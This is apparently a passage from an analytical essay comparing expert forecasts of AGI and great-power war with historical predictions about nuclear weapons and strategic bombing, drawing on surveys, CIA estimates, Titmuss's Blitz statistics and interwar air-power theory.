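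People who work on AI safety gave almost the same date for AGI as the security practitioners. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, covered 59 people attending a summit on threats to humanity's survival. Their median was 2033, a year later than the practitioners'. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. This includes physical work, and some respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone. If both surveys had used the same definition, the safety leaders might have given a slightly earlier date than the practitioners, but the two would still have been close.

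Both groups consist largely of people who already took AI seriously. One commenter on the safety survey pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. Another cited a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers from autumn 2023, in which half of the median dates for full automation of work fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120. Full automation is a higher bar than AGI, and AI has advanced a lot since 2023. Even so, people working in AI did not always expect it soon, and on this evidence interest in advanced AI may predict someone's timeline better than their profession does.

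### Expecting a world war

The Atlantic Council's respondents took the risk of war seriously, whatever they thought about AI. Just over 40% expected another world war by 2036, meaning a conflict among great powers on several fronts. *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues) reported a similar share a year earlier. Of those who expected such a war, 43% thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, 25% in Eastern Europe and 13% in the Middle East. Of all respondents, 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within the decade, up from 50% two years before.

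The 40% is the share of respondents who said yes, not the probability of a world war. If people answered yes only when they thought war more likely than not, the group's average estimate could be anywhere from about 20% to about 70%. It would be about 20% if those who said yes were barely over 50% sure and everyone else thought war impossible, and about 70% if those who said yes were certain and everyone else was just under 50%. Even 20% would be hard to derive from the postwar record alone, since, as Matthew Kroenig of the Atlantic Council notes in a commentary on the results, there has been no great-power war in eighty years. These specialists do not seem to have based their estimates on that record.

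The respondents who expected a world war may not have had AI in mind as a cause. Aylward and colleagues report the expectations of AGI and of world war separately. The two shares add up to about 100%, so almost nobody may have expected both, or everyone who expected a world war could also have expected AGI. The published triggers are places, which leaves open what would make a crisis there more dangerous than past ones. In addition, 56% of respondents thought AI would have a positive effect on global affairs on balance, an odd answer for anyone who believed AI was likely to cause a world war.

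When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked national security practitioners how AI would affect the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 54% said AI would increase the risk, 7% said it would reduce it and 27% were unsure. The danger of military AI that respondents most often ranked in their top three was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could control, which resembles Brundage's flash war.

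But when asked how AI would reshape conflict, only 23% expected new great-power conflict. Another 19% expected more frequent regional conflicts, 15% expected no significant change, and the largest group, 32%, was unsure. The answers to the two questions are compatible because a risk can grow and still be small. A headline could accurately report that most security experts think AI raises the risk of conflict with China, or that fewer than one in four expect AI to bring new great-power conflict, but either could mislead on its own.

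### The question nobody seems to have asked

Researchers could test whether specialists underrate AI's effect on war by asking both groups how likely a great-power war is if AGI arrives by a certain date, and how likely it is if AGI does not. No published survey appears to have done this. The AI safety leaders gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but they were not asked about great-power war. They did place relations between China and the United States among the areas that most needed more resources.

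CFR came closest to comparing security scholars with AI researchers, since it asked both groups the same question about military AI. According to its questionnaire, it collected professional details to allow comparisons between expert communities. Brandt and Segal break down by age the answers on who will build advanced AI, but they don't break down the answers on war by profession. That breakdown would be worth publishing, although with about 65 security scholars and 40 AI researchers, it could reveal only a large difference.

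A made-up example shows why the two-part question matters. Suppose both groups put the chance of war over some period at 20% with AGI and 10% without it. If the AI-focused analysts think AGI has a 90% chance of arriving in time and the security specialists think 30%, their overall estimates of war will be 19% and 13%. That gap would come entirely from their disagreement about when AGI will arrive. The groups could also agree on the date and differ only on how AGI would change the chance of war. The similar medians of 2032 and 2033 may point to this second possibility, at least for the parts of each group that follow AI closely.

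The existing questions are also too vague to check the answers later. CFR did not define great-power conflict, so one respondent might have pictured a collision between warships and another a nuclear exchange. "More likely" also has no stated baseline, so a person who gave that answer may still have been right even if war does not come by 2035. A scorable question would need a deadline, a threshold such as a number of deaths in direct fighting between two named states, and a probability, as in forecasting tournaments.

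Specialists might find such questions hard. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AGI, and 17 of the 111 gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 10% date after their 50% date. Some survey organisers may also not want forecasts that can be scored. In the introduction to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), the full version of its results, Peter Engelke writes that the aim is to provoke deeper thinking and that, in the discipline of foresight, the future is considered impossible to predict.

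## How strategists judged nuclear weapons, 1939–1960

It is too early to judge specialists' predictions about AI, but an earlier generation left many dated predictions about nuclear weapons, and events have tested most of them. The bomb was a sharp break from earlier weapons. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 220 ordinary bombers would have been needed to do the damage that one aircraft did at Hiroshima. If experts on war tend to miss technological shocks, we would expect them to have misjudged the bomb badly. Some did, but scientists and engineers made several of the largest errors.

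### Whether the bomb would work

When physicists first discussed an atomic bomb in 1939, there seemed to be good reasons why it could not work. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to grow. Slowing the neutrons might help, but a slow reaction would burst its container after releasing little more energy than ordinary explosives.

Early in 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, saw a way round this. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* proposed separating out the rare uranium-235, in which fast neutrons could sustain the reaction. Each neutron would split another nucleus within a few billionths of a second, releasing much of the energy before the metal flew apart. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a sphere of only about 600 grams could sustain a chain reaction. According to a 1994 correction, they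 had assumed the nuclei were about three times easier to hit than they are. Neutrons travel three times as far between collisions as this implied, so the sphere has to be three times as wide and 27 times as heavy, or about 16 kilograms.

Frisch and Peierls also thought that separating enough uranium might take only several months, but the United States needed about three years and enormous factories. They were right that the bomb was possible but much too optimistic about how easy it would be, and their optimism may have helped to get the work started. The memorandum led to a British committee whose 1941 report significantly influenced the American programme, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. The two men could not sit on the committee because they were refugees.

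Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to President Truman, was the most famous doubter. Truman recalled that in April 1945 Leahy predicted the bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert on explosives. In a passage that the website Quotewise attributes to him, Leahy later blamed his mistake on his long experience with explosives in the Navy. His case fits the complaint of AI-focused analysts better than any other, because his expertise made him worse at predicting the new weapon. But the armed forces did not generally share his view. General Leslie Groves, whom the Army had put in charge of building the bomb, expected it to work.

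### When the Soviet Union would have one

Groves overestimated how long the American monopoly would last. He commonly estimated about twenty years, and in December 1945 he told a public meeting that the bomb was a problem for their grandchildren. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Groves had two reasons for his confidence. The first was control of uranium. He headed the trust through which the United States and Britain acquired the metal, and in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) reported that the trust's group of nations controlled 97% of output from the countries then producing it. The second was the difficulty of building the factories. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes industrialists advising a government committee on this in June 1945. Rafferty, of the chemical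 company Union Carbide, thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant like the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which used over five million delicate screens to separate uranium-235. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which does not require such a plant.

Others with inside knowledge were almost exactly right. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, told the Secretary of War in 1944 that the monopoly could last no more than three or four years, according to Notre Dame Magazine's *A Momentous Rush to Judgment*. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), who were working on the bomb in Chicago, similarly thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. They argued that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts since 1940 and that the Soviet Union,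 with a fifth of the world's land, probably had uranium. In 1946 the political scientist Bernard Brodie, who had no part in the project, estimated that other powers would be able to make bombs in quantity in five to ten years, which was far closer than Groves's estimate.

The CIA analysts who misjudged when the Soviet Union would test a bomb were nuclear physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section, although their failure is often blamed on ignorance of technology. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how their estimates became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, a range that missed the true date by only four months. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, from July 1948, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as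 the most probable. Analysts repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test and, according to the National Security Archive, again in September 1949, three days before Truman announced the test.

The analysts had evidence that should have changed their minds. A chemical works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the entire United States produced three to five tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of this purity was to extract uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But prewar geological surveys indicated that the Soviets did not have that much ore. The analysts trusted the surveys and concluded that the programme was going badly. In fact, the Soviets had been mining uranium in the Urals since at least 1946.

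Steury also faults the analysts for using the American project as their timetable. The Soviets had advantages that the Americans lacked, including captured German scientists, stolen secrets and the knowledge that a bomb could work. Another surprise followed in August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon only nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. That weapon was much less powerful than the American one, and the Soviets did not match the American design until 1955.

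Bush had been right about the monopoly, but he was wrong about missiles. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that nobody in the world knew how to fire a rocket carrying an atomic bomb accurately from one continent to another, or would for a very long time, and he advised disregarding the idea. He was judging missiles by the bombs of 1945, which were heavy and had to land close to their target. Hydrogen bombs could be much lighter for their power, and were so destructive that a miss of a few miles hardly mattered. In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann concluded that this made intercontinental missiles practical and recommended a crash programme to build them. The Soviets flew one in August 1957.

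Officials had caught up by December 1954. That month, the Planning Board (1954) of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy, expected the Soviets to have operational missiles in about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest. The Soviets had their first few ready around the start of 1960.

In most of these errors, the technology arrived sooner than officials expected, and not all of the errors came from people ignorant of the technology. There were also errors in the other direction. The US Air Force, for example, spent fifteen years and about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered bomber that never flew.

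### What the bomb would do to war

Frisch and Peierls wrote that they did not feel competent to discuss the bomb's strategic value, but they foresaw much of the strategy of the next fifty years. They argued that no shelter would protect large numbers of people, so the best reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They concluded that Britain should build one even with no intention of attacking with it. They also expected radioactive fallout to kill so many civilians that the weapon might be unsuitable for Britain to use.

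Franck and colleagues also saw no technical defence, but they drew the more frightening conclusion that nuclear weapons favoured the aggressor more heavily than any other type of warfare. An enemy could hide bombs in every major American city and explode them all at once. They doubted that the United States could retaliate well, because its aircraft would have to reach an enemy whose people and factories might be spread over a huge territory. Having more bombs would not help, and an enemy afraid of being outnumbered might even be tempted to strike first. Without an international agreement, they thought, the only protection was to scatter American industry and the people of the big cities across the country.

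Even these scientists underestimated how quickly the bomb would develop. They suggested that in ten years a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT. The first test, five weeks later, produced an explosion of about that size.

Two academics soon questioned whether the attacker had the advantage. At a conference in Chicago in September 1945, the economist Jacob Viner argued that a country attacked with atomic bombs could still reply in kind, so surprise would gain the attacker little. The bomb would then be a force for peace. Brodie, who was known for his books on naval strategy, developed this idea in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946). If 2,000 bombs could destroy a country's economy, it would hardly matter that the country had 6,000 of its own. Military superiority would lose much of its value, and the main purpose of armed forces would be to avert wars rather than win them. Deterrence would work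 only if a country's means of retaliation could survive an attack, so Brodie called protecting them the first task of American security policy.

William Borden, a young former bomber pilot, disagreed. He had seen a German V-2 rocket streak past his aircraft during the war, and in *There Will Be No Time* (1946) he expected countries to fight with atomic missiles. He argued that a sensible attacker would aim them at the other side's nuclear forces rather than its cities, because a successful attack would prevent retaliation. Borden, unlike Bush, was right about missiles. He was also right that retaliation was not guaranteed. At RAND in the 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues found that a surprise attack could destroy many American bombers at their bases.

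In the 1960s, however, the superpowers put missiles in submarines and hardened silos, so neither could count on disarming the other. Brodie had hoped for this outcome, but it took years of deliberate effort. Fearon's argument about AGI starts from the same logic.

Military planners treated the bomb more like a larger version of existing bombs. In October 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a report that assigned the bomb to strategic attacks on concentrated industry, as the historian Gian Gentile describes. In May 1949 a committee the Chiefs had set up reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The historian David Holloway notes that this assumption then went into the American war plan.

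This judgement was reasonable at the time, because the United States had fewer than 300 atomic bombs even in mid-1950, and far heavier conventional bombing of Germany had not ended the war without an invasion. Brodie and Viner were describing a world in which both sides had plenty of bombs, which was still some years away. Hydrogen bombs made the planners' view out of date. By December 1954 the Council's Planning Board thought that a total war would threaten the survival of both Western civilisation and the Soviet system, and that this might deter both sides. Many officials still resisted the idea. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) finds that the school that wanted American superiority dominated policy in the 1950s, while civilian strategists argued for accepting mutual vulnerability.

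### Whether there would be a war

Understanding the weapon did not make people good at predicting war. Franck and colleagues thought that only the political organisation of the world could protect people, through an international authority or, failing that, a specific agreement to prevent an arms race. They correctly predicted a race if there was no agreement. Albert Einstein and many other scientists argued that the choice was between world government and catastrophe, but neither came about.

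Some forecasts had dates. In December 1960 the novelist and trained scientist C. P. Snow told an American audience that if the arms race continued and more countries got the bomb, some of these weapons were certain to go off within ten years at most. The race continued and France and China joined it, but there was no nuclear explosion in war or by accident in those ten years.

Leahy at first doubted that the bomb would explode at all. He later wrote in his memoirs that an atomic attack on the United States was a "practical certainty" some day, according to a 1950 news report, *A-Bombing of Japan Was Needless*. He was wrong about the bomb, and the attack he predicted has not happened, although he set no date for it.

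Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, thought the chances of preserving world peace would be much better if the United States stayed ahead in atomic weapons. Brodie would have rejected this reasoning. The United States did have more weapons for many years. Its lead may have discouraged a Soviet attack, but it also made some Americans want to attack while they still could.

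The CIA office that had missed the Soviet bomb made the most successful forecast of Soviet behaviour. Its analysts consistently judged that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. This was unpopular in Washington, but Steury cites another CIA historian who considers it the office's most important contribution of those years. George Kennan, a diplomat who had spent much of his career studying the Soviet Union, also judged correctly that its leaders were patient and would avoid a gamble on all-out war. He based this on Soviet politics and history rather than on the bomb. AI-focused analysts distrust this kind of regional expertise.

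The same CIA office, however, failed to anticipate the Korean War, in which American and Chinese armies fought each other from late 1950. If China already counted as a great power, this was a great-power war, the kind this debate is about. It began about five years after Hiroshima, and neither side used a nuclear weapon.

### The argument for attacking first

The American monopoly gave the United States a motive for preventive war, because its advantage was certain to shrink. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to use that advantage while it lasted. Perkins's *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* concludes that in the years after 1945 Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war to force the Soviet Union into a world government and so prevent a later, far worse war. *Historical Trends on Preemption* finds similar reasoning in Winston Churchill. Von Neumann,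 who would be right about missiles, also favoured an early attack. According to his obituary in *Life* magazine, he asked in 1950 why the bombing should happen tomorrow and not today.

Gentile writes that the idea of striking first became widespread among military planners, although leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked it. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, openly called for a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his remarks. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if he got the order.

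*NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper of April 1950, gives the government's reasons for refusing. It warned that by 1954 Soviet atomic weapons might put the United States in a disastrous position. Paul Nitze, the State Department official who led the work, thought war considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter in a biography of him. Even so, Nitze and his colleagues rejected a surprise attack.

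They objected first that preventive war would not work. Atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The United States would then face a long war that would destroy much of what it wanted to protect. They also thought that a surprise attack would be morally corrosive for Americans and would repel people in other countries. Even if the United States won, it would have to try to build a stable order among nations that no longer trusted it. *Time* magazine reached a similar verdict that year in *Background For War*, which set the moral question aside and called preventive war in 1950 "military nonsense".

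The first objection depended on the planners' modest view of the bomb. If officials in 1950 had believed that atomic bombs could win a war in a few days, they would have had a stronger reason to start one. Overestimating the weapon could have been more dangerous than underestimating it. Weisiger similarly fears that leaders will believe exaggerated claims about military AI.

This objection weakened as hydrogen bombs arrived, and the argument for preventive war returned. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly common in Washington from 1945 until late 1954, and not only among a few reckless generals. In a private memorandum in 1953, Eisenhower wondered whether an endless arms race might one day force the United States to start a war at the best moment it could choose. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs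 suggested considering deliberately starting a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a real threat.

The decisive discussions came at the end of that year. At a meeting of the National Security Council (1954) on 24 November, Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned that once the Soviets reached a nuclear balance, America could no longer assume they would be afraid to start a general war. If the government merely reacted to Communist moves, he expected a showdown by 1959 or 1960. He wanted bolder action but did not propose an attack. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, replied that only action against Russia itself would stop the growth of its nuclear forces, and that the Chiefs had not suggested how to do it. Eisenhower said impatiently that if America's position in 1960 was going to be as weak as Radford feared, the Soviets could get what they wanted without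 a war.

A month later, the Planning Board wrote in a draft policy that the United States and its allies should reject preventive war and acts meant to provoke war. It gave a further reason in a bracketed passage, which said that Soviet leaders might feel they had to start a war themselves if they came to believe the United States was bent on one. The board also judged that being able to cripple the United States would almost certainly not tempt the Soviets to start a general war unless they thought they could first destroy or neutralise its means of retaliation. It added that a technological breakthrough might lead them to think they could.

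The showdown Radford predicted came roughly when he expected, with crises over Berlin from 1958 and Cuba in 1962, but neither led to war. Because he never defined a showdown, both his admirers and his critics could claim they had been right.

### Who was right, and about what

Brodie has the best record. He expected other countries to build the bomb fairly soon, explained why it would change the purpose of armed forces, and thought it could help prevent war if governments protected their means of retaliation. Franck and colleagues predicted the Soviet bomb even more accurately, but overestimated the attacker's advantage. They knew far more about the weapon, but Brodie and Viner were more used to asking how an opponent would respond.

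For most of the others, good judgment on one question did not reliably predict good judgment on another. Von Neumann understood missiles better than almost anyone, but he would have started the war that deterrence was meant to prevent. Russell and Snow took the new weapons very seriously, which led them to expect disaster. The CIA's physicists and engineers misjudged the Soviet bomb, while their colleagues who studied Soviet intentions judged the risk of attack well. Among officials, Groves and the CIA predicted dates that were too late, but the government was right to reject preventive war.

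We can easily be too sure of that last judgement now. VPM's *The Failure of Rollback and Preventive War* (2006) argues that history has "demolished" the advocates of preventive war, since the Soviet Union eventually collapsed by itself. The collapse shows that containment could succeed, but not how likely it was to. The absence of nuclear war is also weak evidence about how likely one was, just as a few years without a crash are weak evidence about the danger of the mountain road. It is strong evidence only against those who, like Snow, said that disaster was certain.

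## How strategists judged air power, 1908–1945

For nearly forty years before Hiroshima, people predicted what conventional bombs would do to cities, and most overestimated the effects. Between the world wars, generals, ministers, psychiatrists and novelists expected bombers to wreck capitals and perhaps end a war within weeks. German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941 killed far fewer people than officials had planned for, and the country fought on. Specialists therefore do not always underrate new weapons.

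### The knock-out blow

In *The Next War in the Air* (2009), the historian Brett Holman traces the theory of the knock-out blow, a sudden bombardment that would force Britain out of a war before it could mobilise its full strength. Proponents argued that the sky was too large to guard, so bombers would reach the cities. They thought civilians lacked the discipline of soldiers and would panic, that factories and public services would stop, and that the public would then force the government to make peace. They concluded that a country could protect itself only by hitting the enemy's cities harder and sooner. This conclusion fails if defenders shoot down enough bombers or if civilians keep working after the raids.

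H. G. Wells imagined the bombing of cities before any country had a bomber force. In his novel *The War in the Air* (1908), German airships bomb New York into surrender in one evening, but its people refuse to accept the surrender. Later in the novel, Wells calls aerial war "enormously destructive and entirely indecisive", because airships cannot occupy a city and the losing side can hide a few airships in the woods and raid the winner.

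The Italian general Giulio Douhet expected bombing to decide a war quickly. In *The Command of the Air* (1921), he assumed that 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary material and gas would destroy everything within 25 metres. Destroying a circle 500 metres across, which has 100 times that area, would therefore take 10 tons, or 20 tons with the metal casings, a load ten aircraft could carry. A thousand bombers, half of them flying each day, could destroy fifty such areas daily. Douhet predicted that the people would demand peace before their army and navy had time to mobilise. As evidence that they would panic, he cited mourners in Brescia who had panicked after mistaking a bird for an enemy aircraft.

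Douhet's arithmetic is correct only if crews spread their bombs perfectly evenly over the target. He also claimed, much as AI-focused analysts do now, that there had been a structural break with the past. He argued that the First World War had changed the course of warfare, so "clinging to the past will teach us nothing useful for the future". But even a real break would have given him no new evidence, and he filled the gap with deduction.

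Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force through the 1920s, claimed in 1919 that the moral effect of bombing outweighed the material effect by twenty to one, although nobody had measured either. In the United States, General Billy Mitchell argued that bombers could bypass armies and strike a country's vital centres. American air officers later preferred precise attacks on industry to attacks on morale. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* reports that General Henry Arnold thought in 1941 that the most economical way to cripple a big city was to destroy its power stations.

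Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, gave the theory its most famous slogan when he told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through" (*A Fear for the Future*, 1932). To protect one town, he reasoned, fighters might have to search hundreds of cubic miles of cloud, and no expert in Europe would say it could be done. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) points out that people have often misunderstood the speech, which was about disarmament. Baldwin thought fear of bombing might deter war but was more likely to make countries arm. He expected another great war, though not just yet, and thought it would wipe out European civilisation. The war came, but bombers did not have the effect he predicted.

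According to Airminded's *Strategy Without Slide-Rule* (2005), all three British air ministers of the 1920s, including Winston Churchill, firmly believed in the knock-out blow, and almost all members of parliament accepted it in their annual debates on the air force. J. M. Spaight, a writer on air power, agreed that bombers could destroy cities but thought this might stiffen morale. Holman finds that by the 1930s both experts and non-experts in Britain had accepted the theory. Douhet and Mitchell therefore seem less like visionaries whom a slow profession ignored, though both had quarrelled with their superiors.

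### Fifty casualties per ton

British officials needed casualty estimates to plan hospital beds and graves. The official historian Richard Titmuss describes how they made them in *The Expected Attack* (1950). German aircraft had made sixteen night raids on London in 1917 and 1918, causing 1,088 casualties with about 21 tons of bombs. This was 52 casualties per ton, which the Air Staff rounded to 50 in 1924, assuming that a third of the casualties would die. The wartime rate for the whole country had been only 16 casualties per ton.

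The sample was poor as well as small. Titmuss lists its faults in *The Expected Consequences*. Two raids caused over 40% of the casualties. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130, and a rush to a shelter caused another 28. The official history of the air war also gave a higher bomb tonnage, about 24.5. Removing the 158 casualties from the shells and the rush, and using the higher tonnage, gives a rate of 38 casualties per ton.

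The Air Staff then kept raising its estimate of the tonnage of bombs that would fall. In 1924 it expected 100 tons on London in the first day of a war, and less after that. By 1934 it expected up to 150 tons a day, and by 1937 it expected 644, with perhaps 3,500 on the first day. Each time, officials multiplied the tonnage by fifty to estimate casualties. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where that multiplier had come from.

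That year a government committee assumed that an attack would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties per ton, this implies 600 tons of bombs a day. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime, and in 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. Eighteen mental health specialists warned in 1938 that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which would have meant 3 to 4 million cases in six months.

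In late 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department raised the multiplier to 72 casualties per ton, because 42 tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona that March. About six months later, still before the war, it received fuller figures. These covered 730 tons, almost the whole bombing of Barcelona, and showed only 17 casualties per ton. A professor of psychiatry in the city also reported no marked increase in acute mental illness. Titmuss could not establish whether all the planners saw the lower casualty rate.

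### The forecasts and the Blitz

Titmuss compares the forecasts with the results in *Arithmetic of Stress* and, for mental health, in *Argument of Strain*.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per ton on cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in 60 days | about 60,000 in the whole war |
| Bombs dropped on London | nearly 10,000 tons in two weeks | under 10,000 tons from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
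| Psychiatric cases | 3 to 4 million in six months | no rise in patients at hospitals and clinics during the raids |

For London, the error about the speed of bombing was larger than the error about casualties per ton. In March 1939 the Air Ministry thought that an average of 700 tons a day might fall for a fortnight. At the predicted rate of 50 casualties per ton, that would have meant 490,000 casualties. About 8,200 tons fell on London by the end of 1941, which would have caused about 134,000 casualties at the rate of 16 per ton recorded there in early 1941. The predicted casualty rate was therefore about three times too high. At 700 tons a day, the Germans would have dropped 8,200 tons in twelve days, but they needed most of the eight months from September 1940 to May 1941.

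Planners also erred in the opposite direction by underestimating how many houses each ton of bombs would damage, and so how many people would lose their homes. Bombing drove about 35 people out of their homes for every civilian killed. By June 1941, about 2.25 million people had become homeless, many of them temporarily. The authorities had thought hard about mass burials but were unprepared to shelter so many survivors.

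### Why the forecasts failed

Baldwin's argument about cubic miles assumed that fighter pilots would have to search for the bombers. In February 1935 British scientists detected a bomber several miles away by its reflection of radio waves, and by 1940 controllers could use a chain of radar stations to decide where to send their fighters. An MP asked Baldwin in March 1936 whether better defences had disproved his statement. According to UK Parliament's *Air Defence*, he mentioned "valuable progress" but said it would not be in the public interest to disclose more. People who did not know about radar therefore still had good reason to believe his original statement.

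Some bombers still got through, but fighters inflicted such heavy losses on daylight raids that the Germans turned mainly to bombing at night. The Ministry of Home Security found that a ton of bombs caused about 50% more casualties by day than by night. The Germans also lacked a large force of heavy bombers.

The Air Ministry had also overestimated bombing accuracy. In 1939 it assumed that 27 aircraft flying at 20,000 feet could drop up to 40 tons of bombs within a quarter-mile square. Two years later, a British inquiry into the Royal Air Force's night raids found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

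Civilians did not behave as the experts had predicted. Before the war the London police had asked for 17,000 soldiers to help control the crowds they expected to flee the city. But about 500,000 fewer people left Greater London during the bombing than around the outbreak of war. At most one Londoner in seven spent the night in a public shelter or underground station. Investigators found that workers missed work mainly when bombs had damaged their homes, and even those who lost their homes for good were absent for only about six days on average. Suicides fell, and recorded drunkenness fell by more than half.

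Historians have questioned how healthy people were. Croft (2016) finds that wartime doctors disagreed about how common neurosis was, and that deciding what counted as a normal reaction was partly political. Jones, Woolven and Wessely (2004), in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, found little evidence of a rise in admissions for mental illness but left open whether more people had developed stress-related complaints such as indigestion. Doctors would have had to miss an enormous number of cases for the psychiatrists' forecast to have been right.

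The forecasts also became less accurate because they prompted shelters and evacuation, which saved lives. Titmuss argues that officials had a duty to consider the worst. A worst case is a sensible basis for ordering hospital beds, but it becomes dangerous when ministers mistake it for the probable outcome.

### The bombing of Germany and Japan

Britain and the United States later tested the theory on a much larger scale, dropping about 2.7 million tons of bombs in Europe, nearly forty times what fell on Britain. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official inquiry, estimated that the bombing killed at least 305,000 German civilians. It found that bombing lowered morale, but people kept working while they had the means, and the heaviest bombing lowered morale little more than moderate bombing did. Attacks on ball-bearing factories had no measurable effect on essential war production.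 But attacks on oil plants in 1944 left the German air force desperately short of fuel.

The Survey concluded that Allied air power had been decisive in western Europe. John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who directed its study of the German economy, thought this gave bombing too much credit, because German arms production had risen until mid-1944. Historians such as Richard Overy reply that production would have risen further without the bombing, which also forced Germany to keep fighters and guns at home. Gentile has argued that the Survey's civilian leaders shared the airmen's assumptions about what bombing was for.

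None of these views supports the knock-out blow. Germany fought for almost three years after the first raid by a thousand bombers, and surrendered only when Allied armies had overrun it. Douhet's translator claimed in a footnote that German bombing had broken the will of Poland, the Netherlands, France and other countries, but German armies had invaded all of them. Fire-bombing killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945, but Japan fought on for five more months, until after the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack.

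Nuclear missiles later gave attackers the power Douhet had described, but governments in the 1930s had to decide what to do about the bombers of that decade.

### Fear of bombing at Munich

The most important of those decisions came in September 1938, when Hitler threatened to invade Czechoslovakia. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, told his cabinet that he had just flown over London and imagined a German bomber on the same course. He did not think Britain could justify fighting a war now to prevent one later. A few days later, at Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Czech borderlands. Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine frightful slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler.

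The German air force was not ready to do this. That same month one of its generals, Hellmuth Felmy, reported that it lacked the means for a decisive air war against Britain. The historian Williamson Murray argues that Britain and France would have been better off fighting in 1938. Uri Bialer argues that fear of the bomber strongly influenced British policy throughout the 1930s, while R. A. C. Parker puts more weight on Chamberlain's conviction that he could satisfy Hitler. Chamberlain had other reasons to avoid war. His military chiefs told him they could not save Czechoslovakia, and several Commonwealth governments did not want to fight over it.

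Fear of bombing probably strengthened a policy Chamberlain already preferred. That fear alone cannot have determined British policy, because Britain declared war on Germany a year later, even though the Air Ministry's forecast had risen slightly. But by then Britain had more modern fighters and a working radar chain.

In 1938, then, an exaggerated belief about air power made the British government less willing to fight. Brundage and Mueller fear the opposite effect from AI, but the same belief could have either effect. Chamberlain expected his own cities to suffer, whereas a government that expected to strike first and escape the consequences could become more aggressive. Douhet had already written that the side that struck first would have the advantage.

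### War games and aircraft carriers

American naval officers made better predictions about aircraft at sea. Between the wars, they played war games against an imaginary Japanese fleet at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, with umpires deciding the losses. The games suggested that a carrier's striking power depended on how many aircraft it could launch at once. Captain Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the college, took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925 and roughly tripled the number operating from the navy's first carrier. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, comments on a 1933 game persuaded the navy to revise its plan for a Pacific war into the one it carried out from 1943.

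Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific fleet in the war, said in 1960 that officers had rehearsed the war so often in games at Newport that nothing in it surprised them except Japanese suicide attacks. Another Hoover Institution article calls this remark part of a myth. The record is more mixed than the remark suggests. In 1932 Admiral Harry Yarnell staged a mock carrier attack on Pearl Harbor, and the umpires doubted that a real one could succeed against strong air defences. According to American Heritage's *Early Warning*, Japanese observers sent home a thorough report, and in 1936 Japan's naval war college recommended opening a war with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor if the American fleet was there. Mitchell had predicted a Japanese air attack on Hawaii in the 1920s, but he expected it to come from island bases because he thought carriers could not launch enough aircraft.

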